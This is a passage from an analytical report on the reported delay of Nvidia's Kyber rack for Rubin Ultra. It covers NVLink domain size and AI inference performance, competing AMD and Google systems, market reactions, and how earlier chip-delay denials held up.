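If Nvidia sold Rubin Ultra only in Oberon racks in 2027, NVLink would connect 72 packages at a time instead of 144, making each GPU less productive for some AI models. Customers could still buy as many packages as they had planned.

### Why the GPUs exchange so much data

The largest models don't fit in one GPU's memory. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which five ordinary Rubin packages can hold, so memory alone is no reason to join 144 packages. Operators spread a model across many more GPUs than they need to hold it because each GPU then has less to read and calculate for every token (a word or part of a word) the model generates.

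One way to do this, tensor parallelism, divides each large multiplication among several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before any of them can go on. Xu and colleagues work through an example with Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 126 layers. With two exchanges per layer, it needs 252 for every token. If the model has to write a token every 10 milliseconds and communication may use a tenth of that time, each exchange gets:

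1 millisecond ÷ 252 ≈ 4 microseconds

Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest recent ones, exchange data differently. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts in such a layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that every token shares. Operators place the experts on different GPUs, an arrangement called expert parallelism. In every layer, each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, then gets the results back. R1 has roughly 60 such layers, which makes about 120 exchanges per token, as SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* explains. Any GPU may have to send data to any other, and the pattern changes with every batch of tokens.

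### What happens when the traffic leaves NVLink

A GPU has to use the slower network to reach GPUs outside its NVLink domain. In the Blackwell systems that SemiAnalysis compared, each GPU could send 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink but only 50 over Ethernet, an 18-fold drop. Newer network adapters reach 100 gigabytes a second, a ninth of the NVLink speed.

When tokens travel over NVLink, a GPU can start calculating with the first ones while the rest arrive, so the transfers add little time. On the slower network, the transfers take longer than the calculations, so the GPU sits idle while it waits.

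Nvidia's own engineers had to guard against this when they trained a model on 72-GPU racks. Their software assigned work without accounting for which rack each GPU was in, so a group of GPUs sharing one set of experts could be split across two racks without anyone noticing. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how they changed the software to keep each group inside one rack.

On May 22, 2026, SemiAnalysis measured the effect by running DeepSeek R1 with the same serving software on a GB200 NVL72, an Oberon rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs in one domain, and on B200 servers, which have eight GPUs per domain. The table shows how many tokens each GPU produced per second at different response speeds for each user.

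| Tokens per second for each user | Output per GPU, domain of 72 | Output per GPU, domain of 8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.93 |
| 275 | 103 | 126 | 0.82 |

The larger domain helped a lot in the middle of the range but very little at the ends. At the ends, the best settings on the 72-GPU rack spread the experts across only four or eight GPUs, which a B200 server can handle without leaving NVLink. In the middle, the best settings used groups of up to 32.

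The peak of 4.39 is less exact than it looks. The nearest results SemiAnalysis lists for the 72-GPU rack are at 91 and 164 tokens per second, so it must have estimated the value at 125. But the measured results also show the advantage. The rack produced 1,149 tokens per GPU at 164 tokens per second for each user, while the B200 servers produced 577 at a slower 151.

A similar comparison, SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, found that the GB200 rack had a 3.13-fold advantage in peak output over B200 servers. This is weaker evidence for the value of a large domain because the rack used separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers, and the B200 servers did not. The rack also reached its peak with experts spread over only eight GPUs, so the larger domain can't be the whole explanation.

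Nvidia compared group sizes inside the same kind of rack to avoid differences in hardware. Groups of 32 GPUs produced up to 1.8 times as many tokens per GPU as small groups. Nvidia sells the racks, but the result is in line with SemiAnalysis's and is probably a fairer estimate of the gain from a wider group alone.

### Would 144 be much better than 72?

All of these tests compare domains of about eight GPUs with domains of several dozen. Kyber would have doubled the domain again, to 144 GPUs, with less certain benefit. DeepSeek R1, for instance, did best with groups of at most 32 GPUs in SemiAnalysis's test, so it would probably have gained little from the larger domain.

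*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026), a study by Nvidia researchers, gives a better idea of how the gains shrink. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 384 experts per layer, on groups of different sizes in one NVL72 rack. With 128 tokens per GPU, one layer took 182 microseconds on eight GPUs, 125 on 16, 121 on 32 and 103 on 64. The layer ran faster on larger groups because each GPU held fewer experts, six in the group of 64 compared with 48 in the group of eight, and so had fewer weights to read. With only one token per GPU, a larger group didn't help, because each GPU had to read about the same number of experts whatever the group's size.

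Going from 32 to 64 GPUs therefore cut the time by about 15 percent with Nvidia's new communication software. With MegaMoE, a competing program that was faster at this batch size, it cut the time by only 5 percent.

A model with more experts can use more GPUs. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer, so each GPU would hold 14 in a group of 64 and seven in a group of 128. Those numbers are close to the 12 and six that each GPU held when Li and colleagues went from 32 GPUs to 64. If the number of experts per GPU matters most, Kimi K3 might save roughly 5 to 15 percent of its layer time by moving to a group of 128 GPUs, which fits in Kyber but not in Oberon. This is a rough analogy between different models on Blackwell hardware, but it suggests that Kyber's advantage over Oberon would be far smaller than the fourfold difference between 72 GPUs and eight.

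For training, the benefit depends on cluster size. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) found that, for a model with 480 billion parameters, domain size made little difference with about 8,000 GPUs. With about 32,000, each GPU was 87 percent utilized in domains of 32, compared with 68 percent in domains of eight. The laboratories that train the largest models would therefore have the most to gain from Kyber, though this comparison also covers domains much smaller than 144 GPUs.

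Larger domains can also add waiting time, because an exchange can't finish until the slowest GPU has contributed its data, and with more GPUs the slowest one tends to be later. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) timed about 300,000 exchanges during training. GPUs with identical work reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart, and in an eight-GPU domain they could spend nearly 40 percent of their tensor-parallel communication time waiting. In the researchers' simulations, expanding a domain from 72 to 144 GPUs added as much communication time as was saved by doubling each GPU's bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 terabytes a second.

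Devraj and colleagues extrapolated this from much smaller machines, and they simulated a 70-billion-parameter model without experts. They also recommend smaller domains with more bandwidth per GPU, but that advice assumes a fixed total switching capacity. Kyber would have had twice Oberon's switching capacity, so its GPUs would not have had to give up bandwidth. Even so, doubling the domain size would not necessarily double performance.

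### Counting the dies

The Kyber rack in Nvidia's March plan would have joined 576 compute dies. An Oberon rack holds half as many packages, and if the reports of a two-die Rubin Ultra are right, each package has half as many dies:

72 × 2 = 144 dies

The domain would have a quarter of the planned dies, the same number as the Vera Rubin NVL72 that Nvidia was already shipping in 2026. The table also shows memory, using the reported 384 gigabytes for a two-die package.

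| Rack and chip | Packages | Compute dies | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber, four-die Rubin Ultra | 144 | 576 | 144 TB |
| Kyber, two-die Rubin Ultra | 144 | 288 | 55 TB |
| Oberon, four-die Rubin Ultra | 72 | 288 | 72 TB |
| Oberon, two-die Rubin Ultra | 72 | 144 | 28 TB |
| Oberon, Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 | 144 | 21 TB |

Racks with the same number of dies aren't necessarily equally capable. The two-die Rubin Ultra's extra memory would let a rack serve more users at once or handle longer conversations. Nvidia could also run the dies at a higher clock speed, improve their design or have them made with a better manufacturing process, all without changing the die count.

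However, SemiAnalysis's estimate suggests that such improvements would be small at best. Half of the planned 100 petaflops per package is 50, the same as Rubin. An Oberon rack would then reach 3.6 exaflops with either chip, and customers would be paying mainly for the extra memory. The firm said "about half", so a modest gain is still possible.

Nvidia planned the same NVLink bandwidth for a Rubin Ultra package as for a Rubin package, even though Rubin Ultra would have had four dies instead of two. If Nvidia keeps that bandwidth in the two-die version, each die will get twice as much as planned, which is one advantage of having fewer dies per package.

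A customer could still assemble 576 dies from four Oberon racks of two-die packages, but the racks would form four separate domains connected by the slower network. This would hardly matter for a job that fits in one rack, such as serving many copies of a medium-sized model.

### What AMD and Google have announced

According to 龙, SemiAnalysis wrote that the gap could let AMD's MI500X and Google's TPU 8i overtake Rubin Ultra in scale-up. MI500 is the accelerator generation after AMD's current one. TPUs are Google's own AI chips. Google announced the eighth generation on April 22, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. The TPU 8t is mainly for training and the TPU 8i for running finished models.

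| System | Accelerators in one domain | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra in Oberon | 72 | Second half of 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber | 144 | Announced for 2027; 2028 according to SemiAnalysis |
| AMD MI500 "Mega Pod" | Up to 256 | A competitor for 2027–2028, according to Tom's Hardware |
| Google TPU 8i | Up to 1,152 | Late 2026 or late 2027 |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | Late 2026 or late 2027 |

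Sources disagree on when Google's chips will be available. NAND Research lists late 2027 for both. daily.dev's summary of Google's announcement gives general availability as "later in 2025", which must be a misprint for 2026 because Google announced the chips in April 2026. The 2026 date is probably more reliable because it comes from a summary of Google's own post. On either date, the chips would be available before a Kyber rack that arrived in 2028.

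The AMD entry is less certain. Tom's Hardware described the 256-accelerator pod as something AMD was expected to build, and AMD was having trouble with Helios, the rack before it. In July, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) summed up the state of Helios as "Production Ramp Hell". If AMD's next system also runs late, Nvidia could go without Kyber for a year and lose little ground to AMD.

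Nvidia's domains look much smaller than Google's, but the sizes aren't directly comparable because they describe different kinds of network. In an Oberon or Kyber rack, data passes through a single NVLink switch between any two packages, so every pair can communicate at the same speed. Google's TPU 8t uses a 3D torus, according to Google Cloud. Each chip in a torus connects directly only to its neighbors in three dimensions, and the edges wrap around to the opposite side. Data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between, where it competes with their traffic.

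The longest route in a torus is half of each side added together. For 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16, that is:

4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops

Data crossing a 9,600-chip torus measuring 20 by 20 by 24 would need up to 32 hops. A torus works well for training jobs in which most data goes to neighboring chips, but less well for the all-to-all exchanges in mixture-of-experts models.

Google therefore gave the TPU 8i a different network, called Boardfly. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* describes 36 fully interconnected groups of eight boards, which works out to four chips per board. According to Converge Digest, Boardfly cuts the longest route in a 1,024-chip system from 16 hops to seven. The TPU 8i is the more serious challenge to Kyber for running large models, but a seven-hop route is still longer than one through a single switch.

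Bandwidth figures are also hard to compare. XPU.pub gives 19.2 terabits a second for each TPU. A planned Rubin Ultra package has 14.4 in each direction, or 28.8 in total, so Google is ahead only if its figure counts one direction. The accelerators also differ in computing power. daily.dev's figure of 121 exaflops for the 9,600-chip system comes to about 12.6 petaflops a chip, against 100 for the planned Rubin Ultra package and perhaps 50 for the two-die version, though these figures may refer to different number formats.

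Xu and colleagues suggest a more useful measure, the number of accelerators over which a network can sustain the bandwidth and delay that a particular job requires. By that measure, which of two machines has the larger domain can depend on the model being run. Only tests of the same model on both machines would settle the comparison, and none exist yet for Rubin Ultra.

Google can build domains this large partly because it uses optical links. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) notes that Nvidia's reliance on copper limits its domains to about 144 packages. Tom's Hardware suggested that Nvidia might do without the midplane by using optical links between switches to join smaller groups into a 144-package domain. But according to 龙, SemiAnalysis did not expect Nvidia's optical NVLink switch to be ready until Feynman.

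### Why Nvidia might lose little

The supply-chain sources Tu cited in DIGITIMES expected little effect on Nvidia's market dominance, and SemiAnalysis itself expected Nvidia to fill the gap with higher Oberon sales.

Nvidia can ship Rubin Ultra without Kyber because many jobs don't need it. Meta ran each copy of Llama 3.1 405B on 16 GPUs, and DeepSeek's smallest unit for processing prompts with its V3 model had 32 GPUs, according to Xu and colleagues. Both fit in one Oberon rack.

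Some of DIGITIMES' sources presumably also make parts for Oberon racks and have an interest in keeping customers calm. Still, with GPUs this scarce, their argument about Nvidia's position is sound for 2027. The few labs that want to train and serve the very largest models have less reason to be reassured. They are the most likely to miss Kyber, and they have alternatives. The Next Web pointed out that Google and AMD already win work from top AI labs, and XPU.pub names Anthropic and Meta among Google's outside customers. Nvidia could lose some of this business even in a record year.

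### How share prices reacted

Investors in Asia responded first, on Monday, July 6. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported sharp falls in the shares of companies that make circuit boards, their materials and other electronic parts.

| Company | Share price on July 6 | Gain in 2026 before that day |
|---|---|---|
| Kingboard Laminates (Hong Kong) | Down 18% | More than 470% |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics (South Korea) | Down 11% at one point | More than 600% |
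| Ibiden (Japan) | Down as much as 10% | Not reported |
| Elite Material (Taiwan) | Down 10% | Not reported |
| AMD (United States) | Up, exact gain not reported | Not reported |
| Nvidia (United States) | Almost unchanged | Not reported |

Some of these are intraday lows rather than closing prices. The headline of *엔비디아 차세대 AI 서버 지연설* (이, 2026) shows this for Samsung Electro-Mechanics.

The suppliers were more exposed than Nvidia. Nvidia can put a GPU meant for Kyber into an Oberon rack, but a company that expected to sell material for Kyber midplanes can't sell it for Oberon, which has no midplane. Ibiden, whose largest customer is Nvidia, is a big maker of the substrates under processor packages, so the reported switch to a smaller two-die package may have worried its investors as well.

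The shares fell so far largely because they had risen so much beforehand. Kingboard Laminates had gained 470 percent, to 5.7 times its price at the start of the year, and after an 18 percent fall it still traded at about 4.7 times that price. Investors with profits that large may sell on news they only half believe.

Asian technology shares were already falling. ifeng's *亚洲科技股全线杀跌，原因找到了* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's story, reports that an MSCI index of the sector had lost 8.5 percent in two weeks. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, attributed much of Monday's weakness to profit-taking, a shift into other sectors and caution before US markets reopened after the July 4 holiday. He said a Kyber delay did not necessarily mean weaker AI spending. Shawn Oh of NH Investment & Securities considered the report more significant, saying it created "a wider competitive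 window for alternative AI platforms".

The board makers' shares fell much further than the rest of the sector, so the SemiAnalysis report almost certainly moved their prices. This shows that investors took the report seriously, but few of them can have known more about the midplane than SemiAnalysis had reported, and they traded before Nvidia replied.

Quartz reported that Nvidia's shares were down less than 0.1 percent before the US market opened, and *Nvidia Delays Next-Generation Kyber Server Architecture* (Raghunath, 2026) reported that they barely moved during the day. We can't tell from the share price whether investors disbelieved SemiAnalysis or believed it and concluded that Nvidia would earn nearly as much from Oberon.

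AMD's rise is equally hard to interpret. It was among the stronger chip stocks that day, but the main US semiconductor index also gained more than 2 percent, according to AInauten's *Chip Stocks Rally in AI Trade Revival* (2026). If investors were betting on an opening for AMD, the bet didn't last, as the stock fell 5 to 6.5 percent on Tuesday, according to SentiSense's *AMD Shares Decline Significantly on July 7* (2026).

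Tuesday's prices in Asia would have been the first test there of Nvidia's denial, but Samsung Electronics' results that day set off a wider fall. Two reports gave explanations unrelated to Kyber. Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026) connects the fall to doubts about whether AI spending could last, and Stonor (2026), in *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback*, describes investors pausing after a historic surge.

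Board makers' shares fell again after Morgan Stanley's note on Huang's meetings with investors. Zhitong Finance's *PCB concept stocks fall sharply across the board* reported Kingboard Laminates down 14.65 percent and its parent, Kingboard Holdings, down 15.85 percent. The headlines about the note should have been good news for suppliers, but the reported replacement of the original Kyber design would hurt companies hoping to supply its midplane. Zhitong also mentioned rumors that the AI hardware shortage was easing, so the fall can't be attributed to Kyber alone.

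## How did earlier denials of chip delays turn out?

When Mujtaba dismissed the Kyber report in July 2026, he argued that earlier rumors of trouble with Nvidia's products had not come true. Klein, the Mizuho analyst, also pointed out that investors had heard many such stories. Nvidia had disputed at least three of them since 2024, and AMD had disputed a similar report by SemiAnalysis. Enough time has passed to compare those responses with what the companies delivered.

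### Blackwell, August 2024

On August 2, 2024, The Information reported that design flaws would delay Nvidia's Blackwell chips by three months or more. It cited two people who helped produce the chip and its servers (Wong, 2024, *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*). Nvidia had told Microsoft that week about a delay, and large shipments were not expected until the first quarter of 2025 (The Edge Malaysia, 2024).

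Nvidia replied by email that demand for Hopper, the previous generation, was very strong, that "broad Blackwell sampling has started", and that "production is on track to ramp in the second half". A TechPowerUp forum user posted the full sentence. Nvidia's spokesperson would not discuss what the company had told customers.

The reply did not mention a flaw or a date for the first shipments. Ramping means raising output after production has started, and "the second half" covers six months, so Nvidia could have moved the ramp from July to October without making the reply false.

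SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account, *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, on August 4. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) traced the shortage to the chip's design and to CoWoS-L, the TSMC packaging method that would later cause trouble for the four-die Rubin Ultra. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use it. Small silicon bridges inside the package's base carry data between the two compute dies, so TSMC has to place them very accurately. The dies, bridges and base also expand by different amounts when heated, which bends the package. Patel and colleagues relayed rumors that Nvidia was redesigning the bridges and the top metal layers of the die. They expected the problem to reduce volumes more than it delayed the first shipments, and wrote that SemiAnalysis's paying clients had known about the effect on volumes since July 22, 11 days before The Information's story.

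Nvidia confirmed the central point on August 28. In the financial commentary attached to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the US securities regulator, Kress wrote that the company had changed the Blackwell mask "to improve production yield". A mask is the master pattern from which a factory prints a layer of a chip. Nvidia expected to start ramping up production in the fourth quarter and to earn several billion dollars in Blackwell revenue that quarter.

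The filing also gives an idea of the cost. Nvidia's gross margin fell from 78.4 to 75.1 percent in three months, mainly because of write-downs for "low-yielding Blackwell material" and a larger share of new products. On revenue of $30.0 billion, the whole decline was worth:

0.033 × 30.0 ≈ $1 billion

The flaw probably accounted for several hundred million dollars of that.

Huang told analysts that day that "there were no functional changes necessary", as Quartz reported. Eight weeks later, in Denmark, he said, "We had a design flaw in Blackwell," and added that it was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024, *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*). The two remarks are compatible, since too few of the chips worked but those that did functioned as Nvidia had designed them to.

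Huang had originally said that Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter, but by October the date had moved to the fourth. If he meant Nvidia's fiscal quarters, the second ended on July 28, 2024, and the fourth began three months later, so the delay was at least three months, as The Information had reported.

Nvidia's emailed statement turned out to be true. The ramp began in the second half, although Fortune (2024) noted in August that the new date was late in that period. On the November earnings call, Huang said Blackwell production was "in full steam", and Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia was on track to beat its own sales estimate for the quarter.

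### The racks came later

Customers who wanted Blackwell in racks of 72 waited longer. CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* reported SemiAnalysis's August prediction that the GB200, the version used in those racks, would start shipping in the first quarter of 2025 instead of the last quarter of 2024.

In November 2024, The Information reported that racks were overheating, and Nvidia responded that engineering changes were normal. Data Center Dynamics reported that a spokesperson declined to say whether the rack designs were finished. Two of the manufacturers, Foxconn and Quanta, said they were on schedule, but TrendForce reported that their schedule already put volume production in the first quarter of 2025. Dell had shipped some racks by then, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s First Blackwell GB200 NVL72 Server Racks Shipped*.

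Those must have been early units. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, which draws on the Financial Times, says that Nvidia's Taiwanese partners began shipping GB200 racks at the end of the first quarter of 2025 and were rapidly increasing production by May. They had spent months fixing overheating, liquid-cooling leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips.

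SemiAnalysis was right about the quarter. Nvidia's August statement was also accurate, but it was about chip production, so it didn't help customers who were preparing buildings for racks. Blackwell chips were in full production at least four months before the racks arrived in quantity. A statement about Rubin Ultra could likewise be true even if Kyber racks arrived months later.

Nvidia kept the next version of the rack, the GB300, in its place in the schedule by dropping a planned design change. The systems were due in the third quarter of 2025 with a new board layout called Cordelia. After two suppliers reported trouble installing it, Nvidia went back to the GB200's older board. The product kept its name, but customers lost the ability to replace individual GPUs.

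SemiAnalysis was less accurate about cancellations than about dates. In August 2024 it wrote that Nvidia was effectively cancelling the eight-GPU servers based on the B100 and B200 after small initial volumes, and would offer a simpler chip, the B200A, in their place. But B200 servers were still common enough in May 2026 for SemiAnalysis to use them as the standard of comparison for the GB200 rack. Nvidia may well have planned the cancellation and then changed its mind. In that case the report was accurate when published, but would have misled anyone who relied on it a year later. The July 2026 thread's claims about cancelled products therefore call for more caution than its claim about Kyber's date.

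### Was the Blackwell report "debunked"?

Mujtaba wrote on July 7, 2026, that the stories about Blackwell and its successor, Blackwell Ultra, "were debunked immediately" when the chips entered production and samples reached partners ahead of schedule. But that passage links to an earlier Wccftech article reporting that Huang had confirmed Blackwell's design flaw.

The earlier article is right about the flaw. Nvidia told its regulator that it had changed the mask and written down the value of bad material, and Huang admitted the flaw in public. Nvidia shipped the samples in the quarter that ended on July 28, 2024, at least five days before The Information published its story, so those shipments can't have debunked it. The first Blackwell shipments moved from the second quarter to the fourth, so Blackwell was not ahead of schedule.

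One part of the rumors did turn out to be wrong. Some people had blamed TSMC for the flaw, and Huang rejected that. He also dismissed reports of tension between Nvidia and TSMC as "fake news". Someone who remembered only these denials could think he had denied the flaw itself.

Huang added to the confusion by telling CNBC that Blackwell was in full production "as planned", a remark quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO*. That was true only of the revised plan. His remark is the clearest precedent for reading "Our roadmap is intact" as referring to a roadmap that Nvidia had already changed.

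### Rubin, August 2025

The next denial turned out much better for Nvidia. In mid-August 2025, Sherman Shang, an analyst at the Taiwanese financial company Fubon, wrote that it was "very likely that Rubin will be delayed". Nenni's *Nvidia's Rubin, its next-gen GPU, faces possible delay due to redesign* reproduces part of the note. Shang thought Nvidia had taped out a first version in late June and was redesigning the chip to compete with AMD's MI450. A second tape-out in late September or October would leave only limited volume in 2026. Wccftech put the implied delay at about four to six months.

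Nvidia's spokesperson called the reports of a delay "incorrect" and said "Rubin is on track", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin AI GPUs not delayed*. Harlan Sur, an analyst at the investment bank JPMorgan, later gave the denial some support after attending an investor meeting with Hari, Nvidia's head of investor relations. Sur wrote that Nvidia had confirmed a launch in the second half of 2026 and that all six chips in the platform had taped out, according to Saleem's *JPMorgan’s Big NVIDIA Update*.

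In July 2026, Nvidia again issued a short denial, and a bank then published a note on a meeting that Hari attended. But Sur's note gave a date for the whole platform and a milestone that supported it, while Moore's gave a date for the chip and reported that Nvidia was replacing the rack.

Nvidia began shipping production racks of Vera Rubin between late July and late August 2026 and earned $20 billion from the platform in the quarter that ended in October. A delay of four to six months would have pushed the start to November at the earliest, so Nvidia, not Shang, was right about the timing.

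Shang may have been partly right about a redesign, because Nvidia did make Rubin's memory much faster after he wrote. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Denies Rubin Delay as AMD MI450 Spurs Redesign Speculation* (2025) gave the planned memory bandwidth in August 2025 as 13 terabytes a second per GPU. By January 2026 the figure was 22. Each GPU has eight memory stacks, and each stack has 2,048 data lines. The HBM4 standard starts at 6.4 gigabits a second per line, which gives:

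8 × 2,048 × 6.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 13,100 gigabytes a second

(The final 8 converts bits to bytes.) To reach 22 terabytes a second, each line has to run at about 10.7 gigabits a second. AMD's competing chips were expected to reach almost 19.6 terabytes a second, so the change moved Nvidia from well behind AMD to slightly ahead. That fits the motive Shang suggested, but it doesn't show that Nvidia also redesigned the processor dies or needed a second tape-out. The quoted part of Nvidia's denial covered only the delay.

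His forecast of limited volume is harder to judge because nobody agreed in advance on what "limited" meant. TweakTown mentioned an expectation of 5.7 million Rubin GPUs in 2026 without naming a source. Based on Kress's figure for revenue per gigawatt, the $20 billion quarter corresponds to roughly 100,000 GPUs. Even if that estimate is several times too low, Nvidia will fall far short of 5.7 million. But the 5.7 million figure may never have been realistic, and Nvidia had not promised it.

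In June 2026, Wccftech relayed reports that Rubin's two-part heat spreader warped too much in high-volume production, and that Nvidia's switch to a single piece had delayed mass production, originally planned for that quarter. This was a different, later problem, so it doesn't contradict what the spokesperson said in August 2025.

### HBM4 memory, January 2026

TrendForce reported that HBM4 memory would not reach volume production before the end of the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia had asked for more than 11 gigabits a second per line, so all three suppliers had to redesign their parts, which set them back at least a quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia refutes reports of HBM4 mass production delay* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who replied that the suppliers were still "on track" to make production shipments "in the second half of this year", and that this had been the plan from the start.

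The spokesperson almost certainly meant the second half of 2026, and the "2025" in the headline was probably a mistake. Tom's Hardware added the quotation on January 13, 2026, to an article that already mentioned Nvidia's announcements at that month's CES trade show. By then the second half of 2025 was over, so no supplier could still be "on track" for it.

Read that way, the denial does not contradict TrendForce, although Tom's Hardware presented it as a rebuttal. A supplier could start volume production in April 2026, a quarter late, and still make production shipments in the second half of the year.

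The statement seems to have been accurate. At least one supplier must have delivered HBM4 in quantity by the summer, or Nvidia could not have shipped racks by late August. It is less clear whether all of them did. Tom's Hardware expected SK Hynix to remain the main supplier, but KeyBanc's Vinh said in July that it was running late with qualification. The higher final bandwidth supports the report that Nvidia had raised its requirements, but no supplier or customer appears to have confirmed the lost quarter.

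### AMD's Helios rack, 2026

AMD's denial provides a separate test of SemiAnalysis, which had predicted the delay. Helios, AMD's first rack to compete directly with Nvidia's NVL72, holds 72 MI455X GPUs. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis forecast engineering samples and low-volume production in the second half of the year. Because of manufacturing delays, it expected the mass-production ramp and the "first production tokens" (model output for real users rather than tests) only by the second quarter of 2027.

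Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* recounts that Anush Elangovan, an AMD vice president, answered on X that the assessment was "still wrong" and that AMD was "On target for 2H 2026". The disagreement was smaller than his tone suggests, since both sides expected AMD to make some racks in the second half of 2026. They differed on how many it would make and when customers would start using them, and his statement that AMD was on target didn't address either point.

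On July 23 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, announced that "Helios is in full production", with shipments to start at the end of the third quarter. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) also quotes an OpenAI executive who expected to deploy Helios racks at massive scale from late 2026 and to accelerate through 2027. SemiAnalysis was much more pessimistic about Helios that month.

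Su reported in early November that AMD had begun volume shipments of the MI455X in the third quarter. The first Helios racks were running models and workloads for customers including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, according to *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026). Su expected a much larger rollout in the fourth quarter, when server makers such as Dell, HPE and Lenovo would start shipping their own versions. *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* (Hsiao, 2026) also mentions the first revenue shipments of Helios.

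AMD therefore did literally what it said, although it met the date with a changed design. Tom's Hardware had originally expected Helios to connect its GPUs with a new link called UALink, but at least the first racks were to send UALink traffic over Ethernet, with lower performance.

Whether SemiAnalysis's forecast was right depends on how customers were using the first racks. If the racks were serving real users in early November, the forecast for production tokens was too late by at least five months, since the second quarter of 2027 begins in April. If customers were mostly testing, the forecast could still come true. Su's description suggests the racks were serving real users, but *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Meta was testing early systems. Some customers had probably gone further than others, and the forecast was wrong if even one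 of them was already serving real users.

The forecast of low volume in 2026 looks better. AMD's data-center revenue nearly doubled to $8.5 billion in the third quarter, but sales of server processors more than doubled as well (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*), so the increase is weak evidence of Helios sales. AMD's fourth-quarter forecast is more useful. The company expected total revenue to rise from about $13.4 billion to $17 billion. Even if Helios accounted for the entire $3.6 billion increase, that would be less than a fifth of what Vera Rubin earned in its first big quarter. It would still be a lot of racks for a product that SemiAnalysis had expected to be barely past the sample stage. AMD's fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027, should show whether the mass ramp began in 2026.

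### What four cases can show

| Denial | Did the company's words hold? | Was the reported problem real? |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, August 2024 | Yes, near the end of the stated period | Yes, Nvidia confirmed the flaw |
| Rubin, August 2025 | Yes | The delay was not; a redesign may have been |
| HBM4, January 2026 | Probably, if "this year" meant 2026 | The tougher requirements were; the slip is unconfirmed |
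| Helios, early 2026 | Yes | Unsettled; customers had racks in 2026, but the mass ramp is unproven |

All four denials were accurate, or probably accurate, as worded. The reported problem was clearly real once, and the reported delay clearly did not happen once. The safest assumption is therefore that a denial is true in the narrowest sense its wording permits, not that Nvidia lies about delays or that its denials make the underlying reports false.

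Four successes are not enough to support a percentage. Suppose a company's denials held only 47 percent of the time. It would still get four out of four about once in 20 tries:

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

The four cases are also not independent or picked at random, as that calculation assumes they are. Three come from Nvidia, and two of those concern the same GPU. People remember all four because the problem proved serious or the product was important. The sample also leaves out reports that companies did not respond to, and a company with bad news has more reason to stay silent.

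Lists of debunked rumors also leave out favorable ones, because nobody asks a company to deny them. In early 2026 an Evercore analyst relayed a rumor that Vera Rubin was three to six months ahead of schedule and might ship by the end of June. It did not ship by then, but no list of debunked rumors includes this one.

The count also depends on which cases are included. Adding the November 2024 overheating story would raise the share of clearly real problems from one in four to two in five, but Nvidia's reply was hardly a denial, so it is debatable whether the story belongs.

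SemiAnalysis's record is even shorter. It identified the right part of the Blackwell package and the right quarter for the racks, but seems to have been too pessimistic about when customers would start using Helios. That one error is a poor guide to how far off its Kyber forecast might be. If that forecast is also five or six months too pessimistic, the racks it expects in the second half of 2028 would arrive in the first half of that year, still too late for 2027.

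The wording of the earlier denials matters more than how often they proved right. Nvidia's denials about Blackwell and HBM4 and AMD's about Helios each named a half-year. A product can slip three months and stay within the named half-year, as Blackwell did, but it can't slip more than 12 months and do so. The July 2026 statement named no period, so Nvidia's record of keeping to its literal words isn't evidence that Kyber is on schedule.
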